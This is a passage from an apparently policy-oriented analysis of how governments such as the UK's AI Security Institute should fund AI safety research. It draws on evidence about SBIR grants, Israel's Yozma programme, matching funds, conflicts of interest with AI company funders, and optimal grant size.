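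Howell and colleagues treat a defence contract outside SBIR as a sign that the military has adopted a firm's technology. Their data follow firms rather than inventions, so the contract may be for something quite different from what the grant paid for. Their best-known example is Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in defence contracts. Anduril already had venture capital and might have broken into the defence market without the $50,000 award, so the comparison at the cut-off is much better evidence than this example.

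Openness itself seems to have helped, although open competitions also attracted different firms. Nearly 10 per cent of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent in the conventional competitions, and this difference could have explained the open programme's better results. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was no longer clear. They also used software to measure how varied the proposals were within each conventional competition, and found that winning led to more patents where the call had drawn a wider range of ideas.

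This is probably because officials cannot ask for a technology they have never heard of. An open call lets a firm show them one, and the firm can then tell investors that the military may become a customer. An open call for AI safety research would also show officials unfamiliar ideas, but it would not help firms attract investors in this way, because AISI buys far less technology than the military. The Alignment Project's call was already fairly open, with two broad questions. A tightly specified contract may still be better when a government knows exactly what it needs, such as a test for one dangerous capability.

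The Air Force results make it harder to explain why the Department of Energy's first-phase grants worked well in the earlier study, because that department also set topics. Howell and colleagues suggest that its topics were broader. The difference can only be one of degree, since Howell called the department's competitions "highly specific" in 2014. Howell and colleagues also suggest that the department funded more newcomers. In 2019, about half of its winners had not won an award in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense.

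### Firms that keep winning

Critics call companies that depend on these awards "SBIR mills", but such companies are a small minority. Of the firms that applied to the two energy offices Howell studied, 71 per cent applied only once, while seven submitted more than 50 applications each.

Howell's data suggest that repeat grants achieve less. Among first-time applicants, winners went on to produce about eight times as many citation-weighted patents as losers, compared with only about one and a half times as many among firms with more than two earlier awards. Howell estimates that each earlier award from the department reduced the benefit of the next one by about 20 per cent. At the Air Force, a conventional award seemed to make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards, though the evidence for this is statistically weak. It did not seem to make the firm more likely to sell anything to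 the military.

Cohen, Feldman and Stern, who took part in the US National Academies' reviews of SBIR, defend the repeat winners. They argue that a defence company that is getting better at difficult work should be expected to win repeat awards. Such a firm has to learn how military laboratories, contracting officers and security rules operate, and it may keep specialist engineers together through years when no private customer wants them. The reviews found that SBIR firms eventually receive more than four dollars of other defence funding for every dollar of SBIR money from the defence department. Cohen, Feldman and Stern accept that the National Science Foundation, which funds a wide range of young companies, is right to favour first-time applicants, but they object to imposing its approach on every agency.

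The four-dollar figure shows that these firms are well established in defence research, but it cannot show that SBIR is the reason. A skilled contractor would win both SBIR awards and other contracts even if neither led to the other. The Air Force study could separate the effect of an award from the skill of the firm. It found that conventional awards did not lead to more contracts, even after Howell and colleagues added repeat applicants and data going back to 2003.

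Howell's method has a different weakness, which is that comparing narrow winners with narrow losers measures what one more grant is worth, but not what would be lost if a firm closed. A firm with ten awards that narrowly misses an eleventh still has the staff and equipment the first ten paid for. On this evidence, a funder with one more small grant to give should prefer a newcomer. A funder deciding whether its field needs a few permanent institutions can learn little from Howell's figures, and Cohen, Feldman and Stern offer a reasonable argument on that question but do not test it.

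### When private money replaces public money

Many AI safety groups are in universities, where the alternative to a government grant is often money from a company. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied what happens when researchers have to switch from government to company funding. They used records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone the grants employed. They identified narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40 per cent and later recovered. They then compared about 1,300 people who depended on funding in those fields with 16,700 whose fields had no such cut.

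The affected researchers' federal funding fell by about 28 per cent and stayed low, even though funding for the field as a whole usually recovered within three years. In fields where companies fund research, private funding rose by 29 per cent, which made up part of the loss. The researchers published about 15 per cent fewer papers in biomedical journals, the only journals the data cover, and the missing papers tended to be the more basic and more cited ones. Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up in a given year fell by about 80 per cent of its average level, which was only about one in 400. They also became less likely to work at a university.

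However, patenting roughly doubled. A loss of money alone would probably have reduced patenting as well. Babina and colleagues think the new funders wanted to own the results. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their work or build a company on it, while corporate contracts often give the sponsor broad rights. Of the patents that went to private firms, more than 40 per cent went to the company that had funded the researcher, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance. The extra patents were also of lower quality, judging by how rarely later inventors cited them.

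A much larger withdrawal of public money had similar effects at first. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the 1970s, when the US military cut its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds. Many young scientists moved to industry, and some of them patented more. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents based on science rose for a while, then declined for a long time. Counting patents in only the first few years might therefore have made the cuts look beneficial.

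Without public grants, the most likely private funders of AI safety research are the AI companies. They can pay for research without owning it, as OpenAI does through the Alignment Project. But a company that paid a university group directly might want to control what the group published, especially if the results showed that the company's own models were unsafe. Public funding may therefore be worthwhile even where a company would have paid for the same work.

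### Applicants near the line

Comparing firms at the cut-off directly measures a grant's effect only on those that narrowly won or lost. But in both SBIR studies, firms well above the cut-off did about as well as those just above it, so the results probably hold for most applicants. They may not hold for the kinds of firm that never applied, which a larger programme would have to attract.

The method also cannot show whether a grant increased total investment. Some of the venture capital that went to winners might otherwise have gone to other firms, as seems to have happened with Canada's labour funds. Howell checked for this by testing whether the grant had a bigger effect when winners and losers came from the same city, where they would be competing for the same investors. The difference was small and could easily have been chance. She could not check the effect on firms that had not applied.

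The bigger difficulty for AI safety is that these studies measured patents, revenue and venture capital, which mostly show how well the recipient did, while the case for public funding rests on what everyone else gains. There is less evidence on that. In 2014, Howell found that first-phase grants led to more patents but had no effect on how often later inventors cited them. The National Academies' review was more encouraging. According to Cohen, Feldman and Stern, for every patent produced by an SBIR firm that the Department of Energy funded, other inventors who built on the firm's work produced three more. But a safety group might use its $150,000 to show that a popular way of supervising AI models does not work. Every developer would benefit from knowing this, yet Howell's data would not distinguish the group from a firm that had wasted its grant.

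## What can replace the market test when the product is safety research?

A funder that cannot tell good proposals from bad ones can check whether anyone else will risk money on them. Many public venture programmes require this through matching funds, where the government pays only if the company also raises money from a private investor. The investor has usually met the founders, talked to their customers and turned down many similar companies, and loses money if the choice is bad. The investment therefore gives officials evidence about the company that they could not get from an application form.

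Matching has other uses. An experienced investor can find managers and customers for the company, and a minister will struggle to steer public money to a relative's business if a private investor has to agree to pay half.

### Israel's Yozma programme

Israel's government launched Yozma in 1993 with $100 million. According to *Creating venture capital industries that co-evolve with high tech* (Avnimelech and Teubal, 2006), $80 million went into ten new private venture funds. Each received $8 million, and the government never supplied more than 40 per cent of a fund's capital. A state-owned fund invested the other $20 million directly. Each private fund needed a reputable foreign financial institution as a partner, partly because few Israelis had run a venture fund and the foreign partners could teach them.

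The private partners also received a five-year option to buy the state's share at cost. Suppose a fund started with $20 million, including $8 million from the state, and doubled in value. The partners could buy the state's share, now worth $16 million, for $8 million. They would then make a profit of $20 million on their own $12 million, compared with $12 million without the option. If the fund lost half its value instead, they would not use the option and would lose $6 million. The option therefore increased the partners' reward for choosing good companies without protecting them from losses on bad ones.

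A year earlier, Israel had tried the opposite in a programme called Inbal, under which a state insurance company guaranteed up to 70 per cent of the initial capital of venture funds listed on the Tel Aviv stock exchange. Four funds joined, but none grew and all eventually left. Inbal's investors had little to lose from weak managers, and its terms did nothing to attract strong ones. Most of the Yozma funds, but none of the Inbal funds, became leading venture firms in Israel. Inbal also had no foreign partners and much more paperwork, so the buy-out option may explain only part of the difference.

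Yozma's $80 million attracted about $150 million in other funding, and the funds backed roughly 200 start-ups. The share of Israel's new high-tech start-ups backed by venture funds rose from a quarter in 1992 to nearly two-thirds in 1993. According to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*, most of the private partners bought out the state, and the government left the programme in the late 1990s.

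Technology shares were booming in those years, so the boom may have caused some of the growth credited to Yozma. Israeli venture funds raised $81 million in 1992, $3.9 billion in 2000 and $107 million in 2002, after the crash. Avnimelech and Teubal reply that the same boom produced a comparable wave of stock-market listings in few other countries, if any. They also stress that Israel already had more than 300 start-ups by 1993, that the state had paid for company research since 1969, and that thousands of engineers had recently arrived from the former Soviet Union or lost jobs in the military industries. They suggest that Germany's venture industry failed to take off in the early 1980s partly because it had too few start-ups to invest in.

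### How well does matching work elsewhere?

Matching is common in government programmes that finance young companies. In *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors*, Bai, Bernstein, Lerner and a colleague (2022) studied 755 such national programmes in 66 countries between 1995 and 2019. Of these, 43 per cent required matching funds and 35 per cent put private investors on the committees that chose the investments.

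Governments were more likely to involve private investors when a programme targeted young companies and when venture capital in the industry had been plentiful the year before. More effective governments also involved them more often, although weak governments might seem to need the help more. A rise of one standard deviation in a country's score for government effectiveness was associated with an 18 to 24 per cent higher chance of private involvement. Bai and colleagues suggest that officials who want favours from companies prefer to invest without a private partner watching.

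They also found that countries filed about 41 per cent more US patents after starting their first programme. But they compared countries with and without any programme, so we can't tell from the increase whether matched programmes do better than unmatched ones.

A comparison of individual companies comes closer to answering that. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, followed 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 19 per cent of those with some government backing reached a successful sale or stock-market listing, against 15 per cent of those with private money alone. After adjusting for country, industry and year, they found that results depended on the government's share:

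| Government's share of the company's venture capital | Chance of a successful sale or listing, compared with private money alone |
|---|---|
| Some, but less than half | Higher |
| Half or more, but not all | Lower |
| All | About the same |

The companies with no private investor did about as well as the privately funded ones, so private judgement can't be the whole explanation. But the poor results of companies with mostly public money came largely from years when private capital was abundant. A company that can't raise much private money in a boom probably has a weakness that investors have noticed.

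In the published version, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) put more weight on the amount of money. Companies with both government and private backing raised more than those with private money alone, and much more than those with government money alone. They had more successful sales and listings largely because of this extra investment. So matching may work partly because two investors have more to spend than one. Neither version used an experiment, so governments may have picked companies that were already more promising.

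### When there is nothing to sell

Economic theory suggests fairly clearly that private investors will not match grants for safety research if the expected profits are too low. In an earlier version of their paper, Bai, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) model investors who care only about profit and a government that also counts the benefit to everyone else. Suppose a project costs £1 million and its founders have no money of their own. An investor will pay for all of it only if the expected return is at least £1 million. If the government pays half and lets the investor keep all the profit, an expected return of £500,000 is enough. This is the most generous match in the model, and for the government it amounts to a grant. A project with an expected return of £200,000 and a public benefit of £5 million would still attract no investor, so the government has to pay for it alone.

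A company that sells safety tests to banks could find a private investor, but Bergemann and Morris could hardly find one for their work on what an AI system should forget. Most AI safety research is like theirs, so the Alignment Project is right to offer private investment only as an optional extra for commercial projects.

A government cannot use the model to choose among unprofitable projects, because the model assumes that everyone already knows each project's chance of success and public benefit. The survey of 755 programmes doesn't help much either, because Bai and colleagues left out schemes that subsidise academic research or fund research institutions.

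A foundation or an AI company could take the investor's place, but its funding would be weaker evidence of quality. An investor who backs bad companies gets less money back and finds it harder to raise the next fund. A foundation gets no money back whether the research succeeds or fails, and may never find out which. Its budget is limited, though, so its choice still shows that someone who knows the field preferred this group to others.

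Other lessons from venture programmes do not depend on having a market.

| Lesson from venture programmes | Does it hold for safety research? |
|---|---|
| Reward people for results rather than activity | Yes, but the reward has to be further funding or reputation, since there is no profit to share |
| Plan the evaluation before spending the money | Yes, and it matters more, because no bankruptcy or sale price will expose a failure |
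| Fit the budget to the number of good recipients | Yes, though the usual limit is experienced researchers |
| Be willing to stop | Yes, but officials must make the decision, because no investor will refuse to pay for the next round |
| Use a private match as a test of quality | Only for work with paying customers |
| Let partners buy out the state cheaply | No, because published research gives them nothing to buy |
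| Judge success by sales, listings and later investment | No, because these show what the recipient gained and leave out what others learned |

### Philanthropies as partners

Philanthropic funders are probably the closest thing the field has to experienced investors. A foundation that has funded safety groups for years knows which ones finish their projects and which ideas have already failed, knowledge that a ministry on its second grant round lacks.

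But there are few such funders, and they may share many of the same views. If three foundations employ people who read the same papers and consult the same experts, their three grants to one group may reflect a single opinion. Matching would make this worse. If AISI matched philanthropic grants pound for pound, a foundation could direct twice its own budget towards its favourite theory, and a group with an unfashionable idea would miss out on both the grant and the match.

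Officials can use what philanthropies know about applicants without limiting grants to the groups that philanthropies already fund. They could ask a foundation for a confidential assessment of a group it has funded, and count a good track record in the group's favour. They could also set aside part of the budget for applicants whom no foundation supports, so that newcomers still have a chance.

### AI companies as partners

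Unlike foundations, AI companies can offer safety researchers access to the strongest models and to the engineers who know how those models work. But the researchers may find that a company's model is dangerous or that its safeguards fail, so the company has an interest in which questions they ask.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Under the AI Security Institute's *Application Guidance* for the first round, staff who had helped applicants with their proposals could not sit on the panel that made the final assessment. But the guidance also let each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI had not yet joined, but Anthropic had and was therefore allowed to score proposals for controlling models like its own.

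Public notices from the AI Security Institute (AISI) do not show whether Anthropic used this right or how much a funder's score counted, and AISI did not mention scoring by funders when it announced the awards. The UK government says the Project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, but it is unclear whether the board helped to choose the projects. None of this is evidence that a company influenced an award, but an unsuccessful applicant cannot rule it out. AISI could settle the matter by publishing the rules it actually followed.

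OpenAI and Anthropic are nominally contributing up to £200 million to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, against the government's £100 million. The Cabinet Office lists credits, access to both companies' models and technical support from Anthropic. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of this is cash. A credit probably costs a company less than its face value, and credits for one company's models can't be used to test a rival's. The government's £100 million will have to cover most of the salaries and laboratory equipment, so the lab depends more on public money than the headline figures suggest.

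The Cabinet Office has not said who will choose the lab's projects. A scientific advisory committee will include people from industry as well as universities and the third sector. This matters fairly little for work on vaccines, since the results will seldom embarrass an AI company, but it would matter a great deal if the lab tested whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

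#### Should governments take the money?

There is a good case for accepting money from AI companies. At the Alignment Project's average award of about £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for 12 projects. Companies that create a risk can also reasonably be expected to pay for some of the research on it. If the government refuses their money, researchers may go to the companies directly, and Babina and colleagues found that corporate sponsors often take broad rights over the results. Company terms can be mild, though. OpenAI's own grant scheme asked recipients for a short email every quarter and expected them to publish their results. But a company that runs its own scheme still decides whom to fund. If the money goes through a public fund, the fund can make that decision instead.

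Three safeguards would remove much of the conflict of interest, though each has a gap.

- **A pooled fund.** Companies pay into one account before applications open, so that no company can reward or punish a particular project. Cash is easy to pool. Model credits are not, because a researcher can spend Anthropic's credits only on Anthropic's models.
- **No role in selection.** Company staff may answer factual questions, such as whether an experiment is technically possible, but they do not score proposals. The fund loses some expertise this way, and could replace part of it with former employees who no longer hold shares.
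- **Freedom to publish.** The grant agreement lets a company ask for a short delay if a paper would reveal a dangerous security flaw, but gives it no veto. This protects research only after it has started, and a company can still prevent a study by refusing access to the model.

All three would leave the company free to stop paying. If a fund relies on OpenAI for a fifth of its budget, its managers may avoid projects that could annoy OpenAI, even if nobody at the company asks them to. Multi-year commitments and a limit on any one company's share of the budget would help. A compulsory levy on large AI developers would protect the fund more, because a company could not withdraw its money in protest, but the levy would need legislation.

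A company's use of safety research can be better evidence of the research's quality than the company's donations. If a developer assigns its own engineers to build an outside group's safety method into its products, it is risking its own resources on that method, much as an investor would. But this evidence is biased towards research that companies find convenient, because they have much less reason to adopt a test that their own models would fail.

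### Other governments as partners

It makes sense for Britain to share the cost of safety research with other governments, as it does with Canada and Australia in the Alignment Project. Other governments don't sell AI models or have a favourite theory to defend, and their citizens benefit from published research as much as British citizens do.

But their funding is weak evidence of which projects are good. Canadian and Australian officials are about as new to the field as British ones, and may well consult the same experts. They also have national interests. CIFAR, the research organisation that handles Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, says the money is specifically for Canadian research, so a Canadian team could win a grant ahead of a better team from elsewhere. Partner governments would learn more from one another if each scored the proposals separately before comparing notes.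 They could then look more closely at the proposals on which their scores differed sharply.

### Does public money replace private money?

Public grants may also lead philanthropists and companies to spend less on safety. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the evidence from venture capital is mixed. Brander and colleagues found more venture capital per company, and more companies with venture capital, in markets where government-backed funds were more active, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money. But *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that public money displaced private money in Canada, as Cumming and MacIntosh had. Canada's tax credits were open to many savers, while Yozma made a limited number of investments and then withdrew, so the design of a programme probably matters.

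If a foundation stops supporting a group because AISI has taken over the cost, the field loses money only if the foundation moves to another cause instead of funding a different safety group. It is harder to check whether public money displaces a company's own spending. OpenAI's vice-president for research, Mia Glaese, told the UK government that its contribution complements the company's internal alignment work. That may well be true, but an outsider could confirm it only if OpenAI published what it spends on safety each year.

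Governments often cite the private money their programmes attract, but these totals can mislead. Israel revived Yozma in 2024, and its state fund now adds 30 cents to each dollar that pension funds and similar institutions put into Israeli venture funds. The $450 million headline figure in the Israel Innovation Authority's *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* (2026) appears to include about $286 million from the institutions themselves. The state's share was about $164 million. Even a correct total would not show how much the institutions would have invested without the subsidy.

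A matching rule for philanthropists would have the same weakness. Suppose a foundation already plans to give £2 million to safety research, and the government offers to double whatever it gives to approved groups. The foundation moves its £2 million to those groups, and the government matches it. The government can then report that it attracted £2 million of private money, although the foundation has not increased its giving and the groups it dropped are worse off. Officials would need to compare the foundation's total spending on safety before and after the offer to find out whether the match worked.

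## How large should a grant be?

AISI could have divided the Alignment Project's £27 million into 27 grants of £1 million or 270 grants of £100,000. In Howell's study of American energy firms, the first $150,000 did much more good than the $1 million that followed, which supports making small grants. But university groups and non-profits usually can't raise venture capital after proving an idea with a small grant, as firms can, so studies of academic grants are a closer match.

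*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give large sums to a few researchers or smaller sums to many. Nearly a third were opinion pieces. Only 24 measured research output against funding, and 19 of those dealt with grant size. In 17 of the 19, larger grants either were not associated with better results or showed diminishing returns, meaning that above some threshold each extra dollar for the same recipient produced less than the one before. The other two found that better-funded work did better, but did not test for diminishing returns.

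The funding level above which returns diminished varied widely between two US research institutes. At the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, laboratories with more than about $300,000 a year gained little from extra money, and output fell above about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million in total. Spread over five years, that would be $900,000 a year, three times the $300,000 threshold at the other institute.

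These studies share some weaknesses. Ten of the 24 compared money with output without adjusting for anything else. Nearly all of the 24 measured output by papers and citations, and half used North American data. The pattern may still hold, but these weaknesses make 17 out of 19 less conclusive than it sounds.

Aagaard and colleagues also give several arguments for larger grants. A group may need a critical mass, a minimum number of people with different skills, before its members can do much together. Some equipment costs more than a small grant. A group with a large and steady income can hire good people and take risks. Large grants also reduce paperwork. When the US National Institutes of Health tried to reduce concentration, critics objected that smaller awards would need more peer review.

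Most of these arguments support a minimum grant size, but not ever larger grants. Several studies in the review found that groups of about five to eight people were the most productive. In a much bigger group, the leader may spend nearly all her time on management and grant applications.

### The Québec researchers

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 university researchers in Québec with the papers they published between 2000 and 2013. In health and the social sciences, about a fifth of the researchers held 80 per cent of the money. Mongeon and colleagues fitted a formula that economists often use for factories:

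Q = aK^b

Here Q is a researcher's output in a year, K is her annual funding, and a is a constant for researchers' general productivity. The exponent b measures how strongly output depends on funding. If b is 1, doubling the funding doubles the output. If b is below 1, returns diminish. At b = 0.32, for example, doubling the funding raises output by only 25 per cent. If b is above 1, output grows faster than funding, and a funder should concentrate its money.

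Suppose a funder gives its whole budget K to one researcher, who produces aK^b. If it instead splits the budget evenly among ten equally productive researchers, they produce 10 × a(K/10)^b in total, which is 10^(1−b) times as much. The table applies this formula to the Québec estimates, first for all researchers and then without outliers, the researchers whose figures had an unusually strong influence on the result.

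| Field and outcome | b, everyone | Effect of a ten-way split | b, without outliers | Effect of a ten-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, articles | 0.25 | Output × 5.6 | 0.40 | Output × 3.9 |
| Health, highly cited articles | 0.24 | Output × 5.8 | 0.64 | Output × 2.3 |
| Science and engineering, articles | 0.32 | Output × 4.8 | 0.92 | Output × 1.2 |
| Science and engineering, highly cited articles | 0.24 | Output × 5.7 | 1.22 | Output × 0.6 |
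| Social sciences, articles | 0.19 | Output × 6.4 | 0.64 | Output × 2.3 |
| Social sciences, highly cited articles | 0.08 | Output × 8.3 | 0.38 | Output × 4.2 |

In science and engineering, the field closest to most AI safety research, the best grant size depends on about 60 of the 3,142 people in the data. When they are included, splitting a grant ten ways produces nearly six times as many highly cited articles and almost five times as many ordinary ones. If they are left out, splitting produces 40 per cent fewer highly cited articles and only about 20 per cent more ordinary ones.

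It is unclear whether the results with or without the outliers are more reliable. The outliers include the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, who are the people a policy of concentrating funding would favour. In science and engineering, they had on average 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published five times as many papers, which were cited slightly less than average. Excluding them removes the best evidence on very large grants, but a few unusual careers could determine the result if they are kept.

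Another reason to distrust the low values of b is that the fitting method uses the logarithm of each researcher's funding, and about 2,600 of the researchers had no grants. Zero has no logarithm, and Mongeon and colleagues do not explain what number they used instead. If it was very small, the estimates mostly reflect the difference between having some money and having none, and are little help in judging whether £1 million is better than £100,000.

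Mongeon and colleagues also plotted curves without using the formula. With outliers excluded, output generally rose quickly up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly beyond that. In science and engineering it began to fall at about C$300,000, while in health it kept rising. These curves are probably a better guide than any single value of b, and they suggest that the first modest grant matters most.

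### Would splitting grants raise output?

Even a reliable value of b would not show what happens when a funder splits its grants, because well-funded researchers differ from the rest in more than their funding. Good researchers win more money and would publish more anyway, which makes funding look more productive than it is. Funding can also look less productive than it is, because some research needs expensive materials and leads to few papers. Mongeon and colleagues found that most of the best-funded researchers were older and had important administrative jobs, and many were deans or heads of department. Some may have been named on applications for their reputations, while their colleagues did the work.

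Splitting a grant ten ways can also bring in nine recipients who would otherwise have had nothing. The result then depends on how good those nine are, and the formula assumes they are as good as the first.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) followed 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution over two four-year periods. On average, those whose grants grew from the first period to the second did not publish more. This is better evidence of the effect of money than a comparison of different people, because a researcher's talent and field change little in four years. However, some papers funded by the larger grants may have appeared too late to count.

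Fortin and Currie also compared one large grant with two grants of half the size. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect her best paper to attract 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of one average researcher. But they calculated that the better of two average researchers' best papers would usually beat hers, which would receive 14 per cent fewer citations. The pair would also produce 20 per cent more highly cited papers. Small grants do better here largely because nobody can predict who will write an important paper, and funding two researchers gives the funder two chances.

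Their results support very small grants less than their conclusion suggests. In animal biology, b for articles was 0.40 among all grant holders but 0.98 when they left out the smallest grants. In chemistry, it rose from 0.84 to 1.12. Above a floor of perhaps C$16,000 to C$25,000 a year, the number of articles in these two fields rose roughly in line with funding, so splitting a grant would have made little difference to how many articles it produced.

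#### When some researchers are much better than others

Even with diminishing returns, a funder that knows which researchers are most productive should give them larger grants. To get the most from its budget, it should move money between researchers until the last pound given to each produces the same amount. If b is 0.5, a researcher who is twice as productive should get four times as much.

The differences between researchers may be much larger than that. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research funding. It does so on the theory that people who expect to use the money well will give up more salary for it. The paper estimates that a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 30 times as productive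 as one at the 10th. In its model, the best allocation of the existing budget would raise output by about 160 per cent, mainly by giving the large grants to different people. Funding would remain about as unequal as before.

They rightly call these figures upper bounds, because the figures rest on researchers' opinions of themselves and answers to hypothetical questions. They also found that a researcher's publications, past grants and position poorly predicted whether she had too much money or too little. A funder that gave the largest grants to applicants with the most impressive records would therefore miss most of the gain. The officials in Howell's study had the same trouble ranking energy firms. When a funder cannot tell who is best, small grants limit the money lost on bad choices and let more people show what they can do.

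### Newer studies of grant size

The strongest recent claim for small grants comes from Japan. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) examined 182,810 grants in the life sciences and medicine. It counted "emerging keywords" rather than citations. These are terms whose use in medical papers was about to grow unusually fast. Researchers with larger grants used more of them, but grants of less than 5 million yen produced the most emerging keywords per yen.

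However, Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with everything its lead researcher published in the next six years, regardless of who paid for it. If a professor who would have written ten papers anyway receives a tiny grant, all ten count as its output, and the grant looks very efficient. They also left out papers by other members of the team, which makes large grants look worse. Their finding may still be right, but much of the gap between small and large grants could come from the method.

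*How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) found no single best grant size for projects that China's natural science foundation funded in 2011, the year it sharply increased its grants. Physics projects did not need more money or larger teams, geography projects would have benefited from larger grants, and management research needed more people rather than more money. The grants were all fairly similar in size, with those in physics ranging only from 450,000 to 760,000 yuan, so the study provides no evidence about grants ten times as large.

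Some concentration of funding also seems to improve results. Nakajima, Shudo and Masuda (2022), in *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grant networks*, studied 7,026 joint grants from the US National Science Foundation. Institutions with many joint grants tended to work with one another, and the grants they shared received more citations per dollar than the comparison group. But the study excluded grants with fewer than five papers, which leaves out most of the failures.

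Much of the evidence for small grants comes from Canada, which has itself been moving towards larger ones. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) found that Canada's science and engineering council spent more over the past two decades but funded fewer projects, especially after 2017.

### Centres of excellence

Evidence from Denmark suggests that much larger awards can be productive, at least up to a point. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) studied 57 Danish centres of excellence, which are large research groups that receive generous funding for several years. Most had grants lasting up to ten years. The centres' papers received about twice as many citations as the world average for their fields. Average citations rose with the size of the grant up to about €1.45 million a year and then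 fell. The share of papers among the most cited 10% showed no clear link with grant size.

The largest centres started well, but their citations declined over time, while those of the smaller centres tended to improve. Bloch and colleagues suggest that large centres may be harder to coordinate. The centres also raised almost as much from other funders as they received from their main grant. Most of their spending on new staff went to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so a count of senior grant holders can miss many of the people a large grant supports.

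Denmark chose these centres because their leaders were already outstanding, and Bloch and colleagues had no comparison group, so the same people might have done as well with less money. They describe a Japanese study that did have a comparison group, with mixed results. Centre funding raised the number of papers in four of eight fields and citations in three, including information science, but citations fell in mathematics and physics. In a Scandinavian study covered by Aagaard and colleagues, already successful groups gained less from becoming centres than less recognised groups did.

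### The smallest useful grant for AI safety

The Québec formula has no minimum. With b at 0.32, it implies that 1,000 grants of £1,000 would produce far more than one grant of £1 million, although nobody can hire a researcher for £1,000. A more realistic version subtracts a minimum viable cost, m, the amount a group must spend before it can expect any result:

Q = a(K − m)^b, or nothing if K is below m

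If there are plenty of equally good applicants, a funder gets the most for its money when each grant equals m/(1 − b), where m is the minimum cost. The best grant is about one and a half times the minimum cost at b = 0.32, twice at b = 0.5, and 12.5 times at b = 0.92. Nobody seems to have measured b for AI safety research, so the multiple is a guess. The minimum cost is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on staff and computing.

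The table estimates the minimum cost of a year's work, assuming that a researcher or engineer costs £120,000 a year, including pension, taxes and overheads, and that one advanced AI chip costs £2 an hour to rent. These are round figures, and real salaries and prices vary widely.

| Kind of research | Staff | Computing | Minimum if the grant covers computing | Minimum if someone else provides computing |
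|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 person, £120,000 | Very little | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Experiments on small models | 2 people, £240,000 | 8 chips, in use half the time, £70,000 | £310,000 | £240,000 |
| Experiments on models near the frontier | 5 people, £600,000 | 256 chips for 90 days, £1.1 million | £1.7 million | £600,000 |

"Frontier" here means the most capable models in existence. The estimate assumes the team modifies or retrains one of the strongest models that anyone can download. To study the inside of a closed model, the team would also need permission from the company that owns it, which a larger grant cannot buy.

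A theorist at a university may need much less than £120,000. The Canadian researchers in Fortin and Currie's study used their grants for students, supplies and fieldwork, and the Japanese grants did not cover the lead researcher's salary. A professor with a permanent post might make good use of £50,000, the smallest grant AISI offers. A non-profit has to pay its researchers' full salaries, which may be twice as high if it competes with AI companies for engineers. That would raise the minimum for experiments on small models from £310,000 to £550,000.

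By these estimates, the Challenge Fund's limit of £200,000 was enough for a year of theory but too low for a year's work by a new two-person team that had to rent its own chips. The Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000 would cover such a team for nearly a year and a half. Its limit of £1 million was too low for the frontier experiment, unless the team also received some of the Project's free computing. Longer grants would need to be proportionally larger.

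If b is 0.5, the best one-year grant would be about £240,000 for theory, £620,000 for small models and £3.4 million for work near the frontier. A funder would do better to set a separate range for each, because a single limit will either be more than theorists can use or too low for the expensive experiments.

Reaching critical mass does not always require a single large grant. Eight people would cost £960,000 a year at these rates, but a university group can combine several grants, and two small non-profits can share an office. A new organisation far from any other safety researchers has a better case for a single large grant.

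Paperwork limits how small grants should be. If each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project took someone a week to write, applicants spent about 17 working years on them, worth roughly £2 million. That is tolerable for a £27 million fund but would be a serious waste for a £3 million fund that attracted as many applications, so very small grants need a very short application form.

### Sharing computers

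Governments can keep grants small by paying for computers separately. In the table, this lowers the minimum grant for work near the frontier from £1.7 million to £600,000, but makes no difference to theory. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites shared resources such as supercomputers, telescopes and large databases, which often allow science to advance, as an argument for concentrated funding. But a government can fund a large shared computer and still give small grants to many of the people who use it.

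When Mongeon and colleagues collected their data, a separate foundation usually paid for major equipment in Canada, and they left its grants out of their figures. So the Québec results show that modest grants can work when another funder provides the infrastructure. They are weak evidence for giving an AI safety group £100,000 and expecting it to rent its own chips.

A shared machine moves the cost of computing from the grant to another public budget. It saves money when groups would otherwise leave chips idle. Suppose 20 groups each lease 256 chips for a year but use them for only three months. They pay for 5,120 chips. If they took turns on a shared machine, 1,280 would be enough. In practice the machine would need to be somewhat larger, because many groups would want it in the same weeks before a conference deadline. Groups that can rent by the hour already avoid most of this waste, so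 any saving for them would have to come from bulk discounts.

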